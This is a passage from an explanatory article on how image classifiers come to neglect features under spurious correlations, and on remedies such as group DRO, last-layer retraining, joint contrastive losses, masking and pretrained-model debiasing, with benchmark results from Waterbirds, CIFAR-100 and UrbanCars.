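The gains from group DRO seem to come mostly from the last layer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared networks trained normally with networks trained using group DRO, before and after retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group.

| Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
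|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO was far ahead of ordinary training before retraining, but the two were almost equal afterwards, so their backbones must have contained about equally good information on the birds. On the other image and text datasets, too, none of the special training methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining. GEORGE uses group DRO with estimated groups, so its gains probably have the same source.

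This does not prove that group DRO can never teach a network a new feature, because the backbones of these image networks had little left to learn from any method. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, and one that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new last layer.

The infrared tissue images are a better test because Oh and colleagues trained those networks from scratch. Giving more weight to misclassified images closed just over half the gap to the accuracy known to be possible. So reweighting can help a network that underuses a feature if the training set contains enough images on which the easy feature fails, as the infrared set did.

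### A loss that keeps pictures apart

Another approach is to train the backbone with unsupervised contrastive learning. Supervised contrastive learning can cause class collapse because it pulls all cats towards one representation. The unsupervised version ignores the labels. It makes two altered copies of each picture, pulls the copies' representations together and pushes those of different pictures apart. Two cats therefore can't share a representation, and the coat is one feature that can separate them.

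Xue and colleagues study a weighted sum of the two losses,

loss = β · supervised loss + (1 − β) · unsupervised loss,

with β between 0 and 1. The unsupervised loss has a weakness of its own, feature suppression. When the representation has too few numbers to hold every feature, the network keeps those that vary most between pictures. These may be backgrounds, and the feature that separates cats from dogs may be lost.

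Their Theorem 6.1 concerns the linear model described earlier, in which animals differ in species, fluffiness and background. It covers the case where the representation is too small for all the features, fluffiness is among those that vary most, and species is not. Among the weights that minimise each loss, the theorem considers those with the smallest norm:

- With the supervised loss alone, they respond to species but not to fluffiness.
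- With the unsupervised loss alone, they do not respond to species.
- With the joint loss, for any fixed β strictly between 0 and 1, they respond to both.

Experiments with real networks support this. The joint loss improved results on ordinary CIFAR-100, as mentioned earlier, and it also helped when Xue and colleagues added a random signal to the images that gave the network an easy but useless way to tell them apart.

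| Loss | Superclass accuracy | Subclass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 61.10% | 28.13% |
| Unsupervised only | 52.32% | 34.11% |
| Joint, β = 0.8 | 63.94% | 35.72% |

The joint loss had the best score in both columns, so preserving subclass information did not come at the expense of the coarse task.

This remedy addresses neglected features without subclass labels or hard training images. But the theorem assumes that fluffiness divides the animals in half. If there are 30 breeds each of cats and dogs, a Persian's coat appears in only about one in 60 pictures, so it would vary much less over the whole training set, and common backgrounds could displace it. Larger representations should reduce this problem. With the unsupervised loss alone, widening the network from 4 to 128 raised subclass accuracy from about 12% to 39%.

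How the program alters the copies also matters, because blurring them or changing their colours may remove the details that distinguish one coat from another. Even if the backbone keeps information about the coat, a last layer trained on ordinary photographs may still rely almost entirely on the ears.

### Hiding the ears

A developer can also create hard samples by covering the common feature. MaskTune, a method described by Garg and colleagues, finds the image regions the network relies on most, masks them and continues training. For a cat-or-dog classifier, this would mean covering the ears while keeping the label "cat", so that the network has to use another feature. This resembles Yunis's experiment, which blocked the digit detectors, but the masking acts on the image instead of the weights.

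Covering random regions is simpler, but on Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that because the bird is small, a random block is more likely to hide all of it than all of the background, which pushes the network to rely more on the background. Ears and fur may be the opposite case. Ears are small and the coat is large, so a random block would sometimes hide the ears but rarely all of the fur. This prediction is easy to test without breed labels.

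### Starting from a pretrained model

Pretraining gives the strongest results, partly because the pretraining data often has fine labels. Izmailov and colleagues took ConvNeXt, a network pretrained on the large version of ImageNet, and retrained only its last layer on group-balanced images. It reached 94.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. When they also trained the backbone on Waterbirds before retraining the last layer, accuracy rose only to 94.3%. The large ImageNet includes many of the same bird species as classes, so the network had in effect already been trained on fine labels.

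Pretraining can be useful without fine labels. In tests with ResNet-50, three self-supervised methods that learned from ImageNet photographs without labels performed almost as well as ordinary pretraining on the 1,000 labelled classes. Networks that started from random weights did much worse on Waterbirds and on satellite images. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) also finds that pretrained networks tend to perform better overall, especially when the training set is small, and that carefully tuned ordinary training often rivals specialised methods.

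A pretrained model can still use its features badly. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen CLIP model on UrbanCars, a two-class vehicle task with two spurious features: the background and an accompanying object. A linear classifier on CLIP's representation was 81.2% accurate overall but only 38.7% accurate on the worst group.

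Their remedy needs only the class labels. They started with 16 million pairs of training images from opposite classes and selected the 986 pairs that CLIP placed closest together. Almost 95% of the selected pairs shared a background or an object, compared with 18% of all 16 million. They then learned a linear transformation of the representation that pushes the selected pairs apart and pulls dissimilar images of the same class together. A new linear classifier reached 81.2% accuracy on the worst group and 90.6% overall.

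A linear transformation cannot add information, so CLIP's representation must already have contained the information the classifier needed. It could well contain information about cat and dog coats too. But this remedy also depends on the training set, because it needs pairs in which the spurious feature suggests the wrong class for one of the images. If every cat shows cat ears and every dog shows dog ears, there may be no such pairs.

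*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports similarly good results with a frozen vision transformer. The method trains only a small classifier and some prompts, which are extra inputs with adjustable values. Without any group labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, about as good as group DRO using the true group labels.

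A more direct solution is to predict the missing labels with an image-text model. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) gives the model text descriptions of possible spurious features, uses its predictions to sort the training images into groups, and then reweights the loss. A developer could instead supply a list of breed names and use the predictions as fine labels. The network would then get ordinary fine-label training, which changes the features it learns.

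The developer has to know which subclasses to name, which was a serious obstacle on UrbanCars. Mertia and colleagues tested PRISM, which asks a language model to list likely spurious features and then removes them from the representation. Worst-group accuracy fell to 3.2%. Even with the correct features named, it was only 17.7%, less than half that of the untreated representation. Breeds should be easier, since lists of them already exist and the method would not have to remove anything.

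The guesses also have to be accurate, because in Chen and colleagues' experiment fine labels stopped helping when even a modest share of them were wrong. But the model would only have to name the breed of animals in full view, not recognise a breed from a patch of fur, because in Hong and colleagues' theorem fine-label training works even though every training photograph is easy.
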